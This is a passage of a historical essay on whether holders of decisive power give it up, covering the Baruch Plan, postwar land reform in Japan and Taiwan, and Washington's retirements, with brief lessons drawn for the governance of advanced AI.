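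This cut off even Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in 1944 to continue full collaboration after the war, but they kept the agreement so secret that most American policymakers did not know of it. Truman had already told the British in April 1946 that he would share only basic science. Britain had to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952.

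The Act does not fully support either reading. Britain was no threat to the United States, so fear of attack cannot explain the refusal. But helping one ally in secret would have undercut a plan to put every country's programme under the United Nations, and American officials gave this as their reason in 1946. Wu also points out that under the Act, any international agreement on atomic energy would override conflicting provisions. Congress had therefore allowed for international control, though it would not share anything in the meantime.

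The disagreement is partly about whose intentions count. The consultants were sincere, while Baruch was at best a weak supporter of any deal that required real compromise. Truman seems to have been interested early in 1946 but to have lost interest by the summer, as Soviet behaviour in Iran and Turkey alarmed him. By then the administration was negotiating mostly for propaganda. It might still have honoured an agreement if the Soviet Union had accepted every condition, but it did little to find terms the Soviets could accept.

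Joseph Stalin was unlikely to accept any such offer. After August 1945 he committed himself fully to building a bomb, and he did not want foreign inspectors in the country. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. The Soviet refusal therefore does not show that the American offer was a sham, since Stalin would probably have refused a fairer one too. But it meant that the United States never had to decide whether to go through with the plan's last stage. An offer that is very likely to be refused carries little risk for the side making it, so the Baruch Plan is much weaker evidence of willingness to share than a completed handover would have been.

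### Why neither side would go first

Even two sincere governments would have struggled to agree on the order of the stages.

| Order | First step | Last step | Danger if the other side quit halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| American plan | The Soviet Union reveals its uranium and, later, its plants | The United States hands over its plants and disposes of its bombs | The United States would still have bombs and would know where to aim them |
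| Soviet plan | The United States destroys its bombs within three months | The parties arrange control | The Soviet Union might have gone on building a bomb in secret, and its army would still be in Europe |

In the Acheson committee's discussions, Bush argued that handing over the bomb in a single step would leave the Soviet Union militarily superior. Acheson wanted each stage to test whether other countries were keeping the agreement, and thought the process should stop if the first stage revealed bad faith. The consultants accepted that the transfer had to be gradual, but they did not want the plan to express distrust. They feared this would make the plan look American-made and prejudice other countries against it.

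The Soviet Union had a similar worry. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, compared the negotiation to a card game in which the Soviets had only two cards: the Americans did not know how far Soviet research had got or how much uranium the Soviets had. Baruch was asking them to reveal both before the Americans decided whether to go on with the deal. If the bargain failed, a government could stop handing over plants, but it could not take back what it had revealed about the location of its mines.

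Both governments therefore faced a commitment problem, because once one had moved, the other would have less need to keep its word. Smaller steps might have helped somewhat, but Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspection system could have satisfied the Americans without seeming to threaten the Soviet state's survival. Inspectors thorough enough to find a secret bomb programme would also have found the targets for an attack on it.

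Baruch hoped that certain punishment would make the promises believable, and he spent much of the negotiation on the veto. His critics, including Acheson and Wallace, thought that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the Security Council's rules said, and that if they were unwilling to fight, abolishing the veto would not help. The threat of punishment was also one-sided during the transition, because while only the United States had atomic bombs, no country could punish it for breaking its word.

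### Why the monopoly went unused

Several prominent people wanted the United States not just to keep the bomb but to use it while it could, including the air force generals Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay. In 1949 the military writer George Eliot proposed an ultimatum to Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or have American bombers destroy Soviet atomic plants. Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had opposed the First World War, argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war as part of a plan for world peace. He feared that a later war, with bombs on both sides, would be far worse.

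For most of its atomic monopoly, the United States could not have been confident that an attack on the Soviet Union would succeed. It had 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and had trouble assembling and delivering them. American planners did not know where many of the targets were, and the Soviet atomic plants were scattered.

A strike would also have started a general war. After demobilizing, the Soviet Union still had 175 divisions, against about 375,000 Western occupation troops in Germany and Austria. Zaidi and Dafoe expect that the Soviets would have overrun Europe and parts of Asia and held them for at least a year. They roughly estimate that the war would have killed millions of Soviet citizens, hundreds of thousands or more people from allied countries, and tens of thousands of American soldiers.

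Voters wanted their soldiers home, and few would have supported another war. Some officials also thought that an unprovoked attack would violate American principles. Truman had moral doubts about the bomb. According to Wallace's diary, Truman told his cabinet the day after Nagasaki that he had ordered a stop to atomic bombing because the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible.

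Complacency probably mattered as well. A government that expected its monopoly to last many more years had no pressing reason to fight to keep it. That mistaken expectation made officials reluctant to share the bomb, but it may also have made them less eager to attack.

The United States also found it difficult to use the bomb as a threat. Byrnes, the secretary of state, took up international control late in 1945 partly because the bomb had not helped him bargain with the Soviets. During the American monopoly, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. Stalin did not behave as if he feared the bomb, and he may have guessed that the Americans would not use it over anything short of war.

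It is hard to say how much each reason contributed, because all of them weighed against an attack. The shortage of bombs cannot be the whole explanation. By the end of 1949 the United States had 170 and the Soviet Union had barely begun to build its own, yet Truman still did not strike, even when some members of Congress began to discuss preventive war openly in 1950. Moral scruple and public opinion may have been enough to restrain him by then, but the Soviet army was still in Europe and may also have deterred him. We therefore cannot tell from this case what a government with the same scruples would do if it could win quickly and without losses.

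### South Africa, which did dismantle its bombs

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It made six in secret, mostly in the 1980s, and was working on a seventh when F.W. de Klerk became president in 1989. He ended the programme, and technicians took the bombs apart. In July 1991 South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. De Klerk revealed the programme to parliament only in March 1993. International inspectors checked the records and sites and found no sign that the country had kept a weapon.

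By then the bombs had lost most of their purpose. South African leaders had planned to reveal them in an emergency, hoping to frighten Western governments into helping against a Soviet-backed attack. But in 1988 Cuba agreed to withdraw its troops from neighbouring Angola, and the Cold War was ending. Sanctions over apartheid had isolated South Africa, and giving up the bombs would help it restore normal relations. De Klerk's government was also preparing to negotiate an end to white rule. Many observers suspect that it did not want a government led by the African National Congress to inherit the bombs, though de Klerk himself gave improved security as the reason.

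The decision was largely voluntary, since South Africa could have kept the bombs for some time. It was also easier than the one the United States faced in 1946. South Africa was the strongest military power in its region with or without the bombs, and it had no nuclear rival nearby. Because it asked for nothing in return, it did not have to negotiate about who would go first. It also kept the enriched uranium from the bombs, under international inspection. The case is therefore good evidence that a state will give up a weapon it no longer needs, but little evidence about whether it would give up the source of its dominance. If the suspicion about the African National Congress is right, the government disarmed partly to avoid sharing the weapons.

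### What carries over to AI

People who want international control of advanced AI now commonly compare their proposals to the American offer of 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe call the episode a rare moment when influential people in a state with a technological monopoly seriously considered giving it up. They conclude that proposals that would normally seem naive can become official policy when a technology is alarming enough, and that support from hard-headed officials can be crucial, though it is often cynical and may not last. They also warn that secrecy can do harm by letting a few people with privileged information, like Groves, win arguments that others cannot check.

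They think the plan could have succeeded only in very different circumstances, such as a Soviet Union willing to accept a junior position or two countries with roughly equal forces, and that better policymaking would not have saved it. Equality would have made it easier to find a bargain in which each side gave up the same things. This suggests that dominance was an obstacle to agreement, because the dominant country was asking others to trust it while it kept the means to coerce them.

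*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that rivals will not see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead, as the Soviets thought the Baruch Plan would. They contrast the plan with the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they think became possible only after the United States and the Soviet Union were vulnerable to each other. Hatz herself defends the analogy even where the technologies differ, because it provides useful concepts, shows which approaches fail and makes bold proposals respectable enough to discuss. This seems right, but it is much harder to know whether people would give up a monopoly than whether they can seriously discuss doing so.

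AI differs considerably from early nuclear technology, which governments controlled. Private companies develop most AI, and it is already useful throughout the economy. Software is much harder to monitor than uranium, so several works in Hatz's review focus on controlling advanced chips. But a trained model can be copied once someone steals or releases it, a problem with no close nuclear equivalent. Hiroshima had shown everyone what the bomb could do before the talks began, while people still disagree about how dangerous AI is. Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021 that AI was more open than nuclear technology had been. That is less true now because the leading companies publish much less about how they build their models.

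For a holder of decisive AI power, the most important difference from the nuclear case may be how long a lead remains valuable. Zaidi and Dafoe note that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can survive a first strike and retaliate, so a rival that starts late can still deter the leader from attacking. They see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop giving its owner an advantage. Bush and Conant argued for sharing on the grounds that others would soon catch up, which would not apply to an actor whose lead in AI kept growing.

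## Redistributing other people's property: land reform in Japan and Taiwan

The Baruch Plan would have required the United States to give up a weapon it owned. In the same years, American officials were also promoting the transfer of farmland from landlords to tenants in East Asia, which required little sacrifice from the United States. The Allied occupation made Japanese landlords sell more than a third of the country's farmland, and the Kuomintang's reform in Taiwan transferred about a quarter of the island's. Millions of tenants became owners. The leading theory of land reform suggests that rulers can be this generous when they do not need the landlords' support.

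### When rulers take land from landlords

The political scientist Michael Albertus (2015) reports in the introduction to *Autocracy and Redistribution* that the most redistributive land reforms happen under autocrats and that democracy has often protected large landowners. This is surprising because tenants usually outnumber landlords and could outvote them in a democracy.

Albertus explains why in *A Theory of Land Reform*, a chapter of the same book. Taking land from powerful people is difficult, and many institutions can stop it. A legislature can refuse the money, and a corrupt or disorganized bureaucracy can fail to carry out the law. A ruler who faces few such obstacles can redistribute land, but he will want to only if he does not rely on landlords for support. In that case, redistribution destroys a group that might later turn against him. It also shows the people who brought him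 to power that he depends on them and not on the landlords, which makes them less likely to overthrow him. And the peasants who receive the land have less reason to rebel.

Albertus counts 54 episodes of land redistribution in 45 countries outside Latin America since 1900. In *Latin America in Comparative Perspective*, he finds that more than 80 percent happened when rulers had split from the landed elite and faced few institutional constraints, and that most of the others were minor. Because this count leaves out cases where the same conditions produced no reform, he also ran a statistical analysis of the whole world over the same period, which supported the theory.

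In contrast, *The political economy of land reform enactments* (Bhattacharya, Mitra and Ulubasoglu, 2019) examined 372 major land reform laws in 165 countries and found that transitions to democracy made reforms in favour of the poor more likely. Both findings could be true, because a new democracy may pass a land law that transfers very little land. *On the Political Economy of Land Reform* (2022) also suggests that an autocrat may redistribute land mainly to prevent a transition to democracy, in which case the threat of democracy would matter even where an autocrat carries out the reform.

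### Japan under the occupation

When Japan surrendered in 1945, about 70 percent of its farmers rented some or all of their land, usually for at least half the crop. A landlord could evict a tenant at will. Most tenants rented small plots from several landlords, which weakened them, according to Grad's *Land Reform in Japan* (1948), because a tenant who showed disrespect to one landlord was resented by all of them. Landlords also became mayors and members of parliament because they controlled their tenants' votes.

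Some Japanese officials already wanted to change this. In October 1945 General Douglas MacArthur, who headed the occupation, told the prime minister that agrarian reform was necessary but did not say what it should involve. Hiroo Wada, an official at the agriculture ministry, directed work on a bill to take any land a landlord owned above three cho (a cho is about one hectare, or 2.45 acres). The occupation's *Press translations* (1945) include a Japanese newspaper's 21 November description of the ministry's draft. MacArthur did not order land reform until more than two weeks later.

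The cabinet then raised the limit to five cho, which cut the land available for sale from an estimated 1.5 million cho to 0.95 million. Members of the two conservative parties that dominated the Diet, Japan's parliament, wanted further exceptions. On 9 December MacArthur issued *SCAPIN-411* (1945), which directed the government to give those who tilled the soil "a more equal opportunity to enjoy the fruits of their labor". The Diet quickly passed its weak bill, apparently hoping to satisfy him. The occupation rejected the law, and after months of meetings with American experts the Diet passed a much stronger one on 21 October 1946.

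Under the new law, absentee landlords had to sell all their land. Landlords who lived in the village could keep about one cho of rented land, or four on the northern island of Hokkaido. Owner-farmers could generally keep three cho, or more if their family could work the land without hired labour. The government bought the rest and resold it to the tenants, so that landlords could not pressure buyers directly. Villagers elected commissions of five tenants, three landlords and two owner-farmers to run the process. Many landlords had seen the reform coming and by June 1946 had made some 250,000 demands for the return of rented land, so the law went by who had been farming each plot on 23 November 1945.

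Inflation hurt the landlords more than anyone had planned. The law set the price of rice land at 40 times its 1938 rent, about 760 yen for a tenth of a cho. Williamson (1951), who had been deputy chief of the occupation's agriculture division, recalls in an article also called *Land Reform in Japan* that this was close to the market price at the time. Grad thought the price almost confiscatory. Valuing the crop partly at black-market prices, he calculated that a big landlord received less than 7 percent of the value of one year's crop, whereas in 1937 the land had been worth nearly nine years' crops. The legislators had paid little attention to prices because they expected landlords to sabotage the reform, as they had earlier ones.

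The government later refused to raise the land price, partly because sellers would have delayed, hoping for more. Between November 1946 and November 1949 the official price of rice rose about eightfold, while landlords held 24-year bonds that paid 3.66 percent interest.

By July 1950 the government had resold about 1.9 million hectares of cultivated land. Tenants farmed 46 percent of Japan's cultivated area before the reform and 11 percent after it. Most former tenants stayed in the same houses and worked the same fields, which they now owned.

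MacArthur's order presented the reform as a way to strengthen democracy and end feudal oppression. Williamson links it more directly to the war. Poor farmers had supported the military in the 1930s because it promised them new land through conquest, and after the defeat might have followed any other extremist movement that offered a way out of poverty. Wolf Ladejinsky, the American adviser who helped design the reform, hoped that new owners would become firm allies against communism. Fear of communism probably grew as the reform went on. In 1951, after the Communists had won in China, the head of an American aid programme openly promised a "capitalistic type of land reform" to compete with theirs.

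Ladejinsky later called Wada the true architect of the reform, while Grad insists that the 1946 law was not a Japanese product. They describe different parts of the work. The ministry wanted a reform and knew how to run one, but the Diet would have made it largely ineffective if the occupation had not intervened. This is very close to what Albertus's theory predicts, even though the ruler was a foreign army. MacArthur did not need the landlords' support, and the Diet, where they had influence, could not overrule him. The Japanese government even paid for running the programme.

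### Why the Kuomintang did in Taiwan what it had not done in China

The Kuomintang took over Taiwan in 1945, when Japan lost the colony. Kuomintang officials were corrupt and seized rice and sugar for the civil war on the mainland. In February 1947 their troops fired into a crowd, and people across the island revolted. Reinforcements from the mainland crushed the revolt and killed thousands of people, perhaps 10,000. The party imposed martial law, which lasted until 1987, and executed or imprisoned many members of the local elite without trial. After the party lost the mainland in 1949, about a million soldiers and refugees fled to the island.

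*Land Reform in Taiwan, 1950-1961* (Kim and Wang, 2024) describes the land reform, which began that year. Rents averaged about 57 percent of the crop in a 1948 survey, and the government capped them at 37.5 percent. Leases now had to be in writing and last at least six years. From 1951 the government sold public land, most of which it had confiscated from Japanese owners, to almost 140,000 households. Buyers paid two and a half times the annual crop, in kind, over ten years.

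In January 1953 Taiwan's legislature passed the Land to the Tiller Act. A landlord could keep about three hectares of average rice land, and the government transferred the rest to nearly 195,000 tenant households. Chiang, Fan and Hsu (2025), in *A Taste of Communists' Own Medicine*, estimate that the tenants paid about a third of the market price. The government paid the landlords no cash, only shares in state companies and bonds that promised future crops. It had overvalued both, and most holders found them hard to sell.

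| | Japan | Taiwan (Land to the Tiller) |
|---|---|---|
| What a landlord could keep | About 1 hectare; nothing if absentee | About 3 hectares of average rice land |
| Compensation | Bonds, at prices based on 1938 rents | Bonds payable in crops; shares in state companies |
| Land transferred | About 1.9 million hectares | About 139,000 hectares |
| Share of farmland under tenancy | From 46 to 11 percent | From 41 to 10 percent, after all the reforms |

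On the mainland, the Kuomintang had promised land reform for decades. A 1930 law set the same 37.5 percent rent ceiling, but the party hardly enforced it because landlords were among its supporters and ran much of the countryside on its behalf. In Taiwan it was an exiled regime without ties to the local landowners, which Chiang and colleagues consider crucial. The party could take the landlords' property without hurting its own members, and after 1947 it had good reason to want a weaker local elite.

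The Kuomintang's leaders had also come to believe that they lost China largely because the peasants sided with the Communists, who promised them land. In February 1951 party leader Chiang Kai-shek told senior members to study the Communists' methods and give them "a taste of their own medicine". The United States paid for much of the reform and provided expert help in supervising it through a joint commission. Landlords could do little to resist under martial law.

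The United States promoted the same kind of reform in the Philippines, where Williamson had moved to an American mission by 1951, but with less success. Chiang and colleagues recount that the government expressed interest, but that powerful landowning families influenced the politicians who wrote and enforced the laws. The reform of 1963 let an owner keep 75 hectares, compared with about one for a resident landlord in Japan, and the government only partly carried it out. American advisers could supply plans and money in all three places, but Philippine politicians would have had to take land from their own allies and sometimes from themselves.

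### What the reforms achieved

Rice yields in Taiwan rose by more than 40 percent between 1950 and 1961, and economists have long credited land reform with much of the increase. Kim and Wang tested this claim with data from about 250 townships. Land to the Tiller redistributed the most land in places that already had more industry and better transport, so simply comparing townships with more and less reform would be misleading. Kim and Wang therefore looked for differences in the amount of reform that had little to do with a township's prospects.

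For the sale of public land, they used the share of each township's land that Japanese owners had held in 1941. For Land to the Tiller, they compared the amount of land in holdings just above the three-hectare limit with the amount just below it. Two townships might have had very similar farms, but the one with more land just above the limit had to give up more.

In the average township, the sale of public land raised rice yields by about 6 percent, a sixth of the growth over the period. The likely reason is that farmers no longer had to grow sugar cane for the state sugar company and could plant a second crop of rice instead. Land to the Tiller, the more famous reform, had no detectable effect on yields. It shrank the median farm from about 0.5 hectares to 0.2. By Kim and Wang's rough estimate, a farm that small grew 480 kilograms of rice a year, too little to feed one adult. Some family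 members, especially women, left the land for factory work. Kim and Wang think that fertilizer, which farmers used almost twice as heavily by 1961, and better rice varieties probably raised yields more than either reform did.

The evidence for Japan is also mixed. Kawagoe (1999), in *Agricultural land reform in postwar Japan*, concludes that farming grew after the war but not because of the reform, and suggests that better technical knowledge and the return of fertilizer may explain the growth. Kitamura (2022), in *Tillers of Prosperity*, uses a new data set and finds that the reform had economic effects. Where it redistributed land, farmers bought more small machines when these became available and relied less on family labour. More of their children moved to the cities, and farm incomes rose.

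The legal scholar J. Mark Ramseyer is more hostile to the reform. In *The Fable of Land Reform*, he argues that it slowed productivity growth by effectively banning leases, which had been a cheap source of credit. A local investor who bought land and leased it out was in effect lending to the tenant, and could protect his money by evicting a tenant who did not pay. The ban may have hurt later farmers who needed capital, but the tenants of 1946 still received land for very little.

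The reforms could still help tenants without raising yields, since a family that used to hand over half its rice is much better off owning the field. In Taiwan's median township, the share of farm households that owned all their land doubled from 32 percent in 1950 to 64 percent in 1961. The studies mostly undermine the claim that a ruler who redistributes property will also get faster growth and so can expect the reform to pay for itself.

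### Whether this was sharing at all

Critics of the Kuomintang see the reform as a way for the party to consolidate its rule. Taiwanese farmers gained property, but martial law kept them from using it to challenge the government. The Kuomintang and two small satellite parties were the only legal parties until 1987. According to research that Kim and Wang cite, the Kuomintang also wanted a reliable supply of rice for its army. Buyers of public land paid the state in kind.

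The reform may have won the Kuomintang votes from the new owners. Chiang and colleagues studied four Taiwanese elections between 1972 and 1980. The party's vote share was about half a point higher for every additional percentage point of a township's households that had received land, and about 0.7 points lower for every point that had lost it. In the average township, about 18 percent of households had gained land and 10 percent had lost it, so the party's net gain was only about two points, too small to distinguish from zero. The elections also took place some twenty years after the reform, and the party manipulated many of them, so they are weak evidence of how much support the reform won. Albertus also claims that the regime might not have survived without the rural support it gained from the reform, which is plausible but impossible to test.

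Chiang and colleagues find a similar shift in Japan, where elections were free. They compared more than 6,000 localities in the 1955 election. Where the share of households that had received land was about 25 percentage points higher, the conservative parties won about 1.5 points more of the vote and the Socialists about 1.5 points less. The researchers think that owners wanted stability because they now had something to lose. In Taiwanese surveys, people in townships with more reform were also more likely to agree that opposition parties made politics chaotic. Gratitude is unlikely to explain the Japanese result, since the Socialists had supported the reform and led the government during part of it.

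In *Agrarian Reform in Asia* (1964), Ladejinsky granted that non-Communist reforms had political motives but rejected the charge that they aimed to strengthen the state's hold over the peasantry. He had helped design both reforms, so he was hardly neutral. But he was right to contrast them with Communist reforms, under which farmers soon lost their new land to the state, because farmers in Japan and Taiwan kept theirs. In 1948 Grad had worried about what would happen to the Japanese reform if the Americans left soon, but it survived the end of the occupation in 1952.

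Autocrats elsewhere have often been less generous. Albertus (2020) finds that authoritarian governments in Latin America that had split from the landed elite tended to give peasants land without full property rights. A peasant without a secure title still depends on the government. Taiwan banned most new owners from selling for ten years, but they could sell sooner if they finished paying for the land early.

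The charge that land reform consolidated power fits Taiwan much better than Japan. Japanese farmers gained land at about the same time as a democratic constitution, and they could vote against the parties that had passed the reform. Taiwanese farmers could win local office, and Taiwan Today, a government news site, counts 35,413 of them elected to various posts in a decade, but they could not vote the Kuomintang out of power. *Redistributing Power*, a study of the island's farmers' associations, argues that the party even let former landed families keep some local influence to prevent rebellion. Still, the farmers' land was more secure than the government jobs that oil-rich monarchies hand out, because taking back hundreds of thousands of farms would have been dangerous for the regime.

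The Kuomintang was slower to give up its own land. The state-owned Taiwan Sugar Company had taken over the estates of four Japanese sugar firms, and under a 1947 law it leased much of this land to tenants. The government did not order the company to transfer land outright until 1952, after pressure from American advisers, including an appeal from Ladejinsky to Chiang Kai-shek. The tenants still had to buy the land, and the company kept enough to keep growing most of the island's sugar cane.

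## Character and reputation: Washington's two retirements

The Kuomintang mostly gave away other people's land, but George Washington gave up positions he held himself, first the command of the American army in 1783 and then the presidency in 1797. Many people attribute this to his character, believing that some people give up power because of who they are and how they want to be remembered, even when they could gain by keeping it. Washington is the usual example, and his letters and speeches show fairly closely the choices he faced and the reasons he gave.

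### The Newburgh crisis

After the British surrender at Yorktown in October 1781, Washington had to hold his army together while diplomats negotiated a peace. The Continental Congress, which acted for all thirteen states, could not levy taxes, and the states were increasingly reluctant to send it money. Most officers had gone months without pay, and some years, according to *The Newburgh Address*, Teaching American History's annotated edition of Washington's speech on the matter. Many also doubted that Congress would keep its promise of a pension of half pay for life.

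In May 1782 Colonel Lewis Nicola wrote to Washington about these grievances. The historian Robert Haggard (2002), in *The Nicola Affair*, went back to Nicola's letters and found that he wanted Congress to give veterans land in the west, where they could set up a separate state with a limited monarchy. Nicola hinted that Washington should lead it. He spoke only for himself and did not propose to overthrow Congress. The popular story that he offered to make Washington king of America is wrong. Washington rejected the scheme the same day, writing that nothing in the war had given him "more painful sensations".

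A more serious challenge came the following winter, at the army's camp near Newburgh, New York. The officers petitioned Congress in Philadelphia, but it could not agree on their pensions. On 10 March 1783 an anonymous address by Major John Armstrong began to circulate in the camp. Armstrong urged the officers to send Congress an ultimatum. If Congress refused, he wrote, the army should keep its weapons if peace came, or march into unsettled country and leave Congress undefended if the war went on. He also told the officers to suspect anyone who advised moderation, probably meaning Washington.

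Washington cancelled the officers' meeting, called another for 15 March and surprised them by attending. He condemned both proposals and told the officers that neither was physically possible. He promised to press their claims and appealed to their reputation, reminding them that all Europe celebrated the army's patriotism and that posterity would admire them if they held back. The Journal of the American Revolution's *A Crisis of Peace* (2019), a review of a book on the episode, describes the best-known moment, when Washington reached for his eyeglasses and said he had grown old and blind in his country's service. After he left, the officers voted their confidence in Congress, which soon replaced the promised pension with five years' full pay.

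Historians disagree about how close this came to a coup. As Haggard explains, Richard Kohn argued that politicians who wanted a stronger central government encouraged a real mutiny while making sure it would fail. Others think the officers around General Horatio Gates, including his aide Armstrong, used extreme language merely to get fair pay. Alexander Hamilton, then a member of Congress, admitted in a letter to Washington on 17 March 1783 that he had hoped to turn the army's discontent "to a good account". He wanted the soldiers to join the government's other creditors in pressing the states for money.

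### What there was to seize

Whether Washington acted voluntarily depends on what alternatives he had. Hamilton thought an armed bid for power was hopeless. On 25 March he wrote to Washington that the army "would moulder by its own weight" and that the soldiers would abandon their officers. Hamilton had a reason to say this, because he was trying to keep the army calm, but he also confessed that he would almost wish to see force used if it could succeed, which makes his judgement more believable.

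The country would have been very hard to take over. Congress had no tax collectors and few officials, so a general who captured it would have gained little and taken on its debts. Thirteen state governments held most of the authority, had their own militias, and were spread along more than a thousand miles of coast. The British still held New York. In June 1783 about 400 soldiers demanding their pay surrounded the building in Philadelphia where Congress met. The Journal of the American Revolution calls this America's only successful insurrection, but the soldiers only drove Congress to Princeton, where it went on meeting. Washington sent troops to put down the mutiny.

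A more realistic temptation for Washington than becoming king was to keep the army together and let it frighten the states into giving Congress the power to tax, while he remained the only man who could call it off. He agreed with the aim, and several able politicians would have helped him. He would have risked civil war and his reputation, but he could probably have kept up the pressure for some time. His refusal was therefore voluntary to a considerable degree, although he was refusing only influence over a weak government, not control of a country.

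By December Washington had less power to give up, because he had begun sending soldiers home in June to save money and had furloughed two-thirds of them. After the last British troops left New York in November, he travelled to Annapolis, where Congress was meeting, and asked in a note of 20 December whether he should resign in writing or in person. Teaching American History's *Cincinnatus Reborn* describes the ceremony that Thomas Jefferson and Elbridge Gerry scripted for him. At noon on 23 December Washington bowed to the members of Congress, who took off their hats but did not bow back, to show that the army answered to them. He then returned his commission and retired from public life. He had made his most important decisions before this famous ceremony, in March, when he faced down his officers, and in the summer, when he let most of his army go.

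### The election he declined to enter

Washington stayed at home for less than six years. In 1789 the electors unanimously chose him as the first president. He meant to serve two years at most, according to *What Washington Thought of a Third Term*, an article that draws on his letters. In 1792 he had James Madison draft a farewell, but his advisers persuaded him to accept a second term. When he finally decided to leave, he began his own first draft of the Farewell Address (1796) by quoting the 1792 text, which would have shown readers that he had wanted to go four years earlier.

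By then he had other reasons to leave. A treaty with Britain had brought what he called a "torrent of abuse" in 1795, and in June 1796 he told Hamilton that he was tired of newspaper attacks from "infamous scribblers." *Washington's Farewell Address to the People of the United States* mentions his age and his wish for rest, and says that whatever had made his services especially valuable was temporary. According to *George Washington's Farewell Address*, an article from the museum at his former home, Mount Vernon, he also feared that if he died in office, Americans would come to see the presidency as a position for life. But he did not argue that every president should leave after two terms. In 1788 he had told the Marquis de Lafayette that he saw no reason to bar anyone from serving again in an emergency.

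Washington would very probably have won a third term. The Constitution did not limit the number of terms, and the electors had chosen him unanimously twice. *What Washington Thought of a Third Term* quotes Hamilton advising him in July 1796 that hardly anyone would risk seriously opposing him. Washington could therefore have stayed in office if he had accepted more fatigue and bad press, so his second retirement was more clearly voluntary than his first. But he gave up only four more years in an elected office, where Congress and the courts could check him.

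Washington also disliked the job. Jonathan Horn reports in *The Secret Plot to Push Washington Into a Third Term* that an adviser recalled Washington exclaiming in 1793 that he would rather be on his farm than emperor of the world. Power is easier to give up when you are tired of it, so his retirement is weaker evidence of what a ruler who loved power would do.

Even so, in July 1798, with war against France looming, he agreed to command the army again, and he threatened to resign unless President John Adams made Hamilton his second-in-command. The next summer Jonathan Trumbull, the governor of Connecticut, begged him to run in the election of 1800. Washington replied that his powers were declining and that he would get no more votes than any other member of his party, because the other side's supporters would vote even for a broomstick if their party put one up. He did not say that presidents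 should serve only two terms.

### What George III said

King George III supposedly remarked that Washington would be the greatest man in the world if he gave up power. If the king did say this, Washington's restraint had earned him honour even from the enemy he had defeated. The Library of Congress's *George Washington, "The Greatest Man in the World"?* (2022) traces the remark to the American painter Benjamin West, who lived in London and knew the king well. West told the story to at least two people, who wrote down different versions.

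Rufus King, the American minister in London, recorded the first version in May 1797. In it, George III said that Washington's retirement from the presidency, together with what had gone before, made him "the greatest character of the age". Joseph Farington, another painter, recorded the second version in December 1799 and dated the conversation to July 1782. The king asked what Washington would do if America became independent, and West said he would return to private life. The king replied that Washington would then be "the greatest man in the world".

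Both accounts are second-hand, and Farington wrote his seventeen years after the supposed conversation. They also conflict, because Rufus King noted that George III had said nothing to West about Washington's retirement from the army. The Library of Congress suggests that West merged several conversations, but sees no real confusion about what the king said. This seems too generous, because King's earlier account ties the king's admiration to the presidency. George III probably did express admiration for Washington at some point, but the only source for the more famous words, about leaving the army, is West's recollection many years later.

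### How honour restrains a ruler

Honour here means the esteem of people whose opinion one respects. It can restrain a ruler only if he wants that esteem more than what he would gain by keeping power, and only if he cannot control what those people think. A ruler who can make newspapers and historians praise him, as a holder of obedient AI perhaps could, can keep power and still be praised. Such praise should be worth little to someone who wants to deserve it, but many rulers have seemed content with it.

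Washington had little control over the people who would judge him. Newspapers attacked him freely, and he had no power over foreigners or later generations. He had also announced in advance that he would retire. Milestone Documents' *George Washington* lists six farewells he prepared before 1796, including one to the state governments in June 1783, six months before he resigned. If he had stayed, anyone could have accused him of breaking his word. In 1798 he hesitated to take command of the army again partly because people might think he had never sincerely wanted to retire.

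Washington denied that he put his reputation first. In a 1788 letter published by ConSource, an online collection of constitutional documents, he wrote that he valued his fellow citizens' good opinion but would risk his fame if the country's good required it. People who care a great deal about their reputation may say this too. We cannot tell from his letters which motive was stronger, because the act he thought right was usually also the one that would bring him honour.

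Giving up power brought Washington honour because educated Americans had learned from Roman history to admire leaders who went home. Their favourite example was Cincinnatus, a farmer of the fifth century BC who, according to legend, accepted almost unlimited power to save Rome in a war, quickly won and returned to his farm. In May 1783 Washington's officers named their veterans' society after Cincinnatus. Washington liked a line from Joseph Addison's play *Cato*, "the post of honour is a private station", and used it in letters in 1795 and 1796. If his culture had admired only conquest, the same desire for fame would have given him a reason to stay in power.

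The example of Cincinnatus did not always work, even in Rome. Julius Caesar knew the story and still made himself dictator for life. A leader's concern for honour also protects only the people whose opinion he values. Washington gave up his power over fellow citizens whose esteem he wanted, but he kept more than a hundred people enslaved until he died and arranged for their freedom only in his will.

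### Cromwell, Napoleon, Sulla and Diocletian

Other successful commanders had much more to seize than Washington did, and they did not all keep it.

| Leader | What he could rule with | What he did |
|---|---|---|
| Sulla (Rome) | A victorious army and a dictatorship with no time limit | Resigned, probably by 79 BC |
| Diocletian (Roman Empire) | The imperial army and administration, shared with three junior rulers | Abdicated in 305 |
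| Oliver Cromwell (England) | A veteran army and national taxes to pay it | Expelled Parliament in 1653 and ruled until his death in 1658 |
| George Washington (United States) | An unpaid, shrinking army; later an elected office | Resigned in 1783; declined a third term in 1796 |
| Napoleon (France) | A large army and a centralized state | Seized power in 1799 and became emperor in 1804 |

Cromwell's rise began with a quarrel much like the one at Newburgh. In 1647 Parliament tried to disband much of its army without paying all it owed, and the soldiers refused to go. Cromwell sided with them and eventually ruled the country with their support. In 1657 he turned down the crown but kept most of a king's power, so a leader can refuse a title without giving up much power.

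Napoleon ordered the army to mourn Washington in February 1800, three months after his own coup. According to the Count de Las Cases, who recorded Napoleon's conversation in exile, Napoleon said he would gladly have been a Washington in America. He said Washington could not have acted the same way in France, which was divided at home and threatened with invasion. This is a convenient excuse, but we can't use Washington's career to disprove it, because he never had to decide whether to give up power in a state like France.

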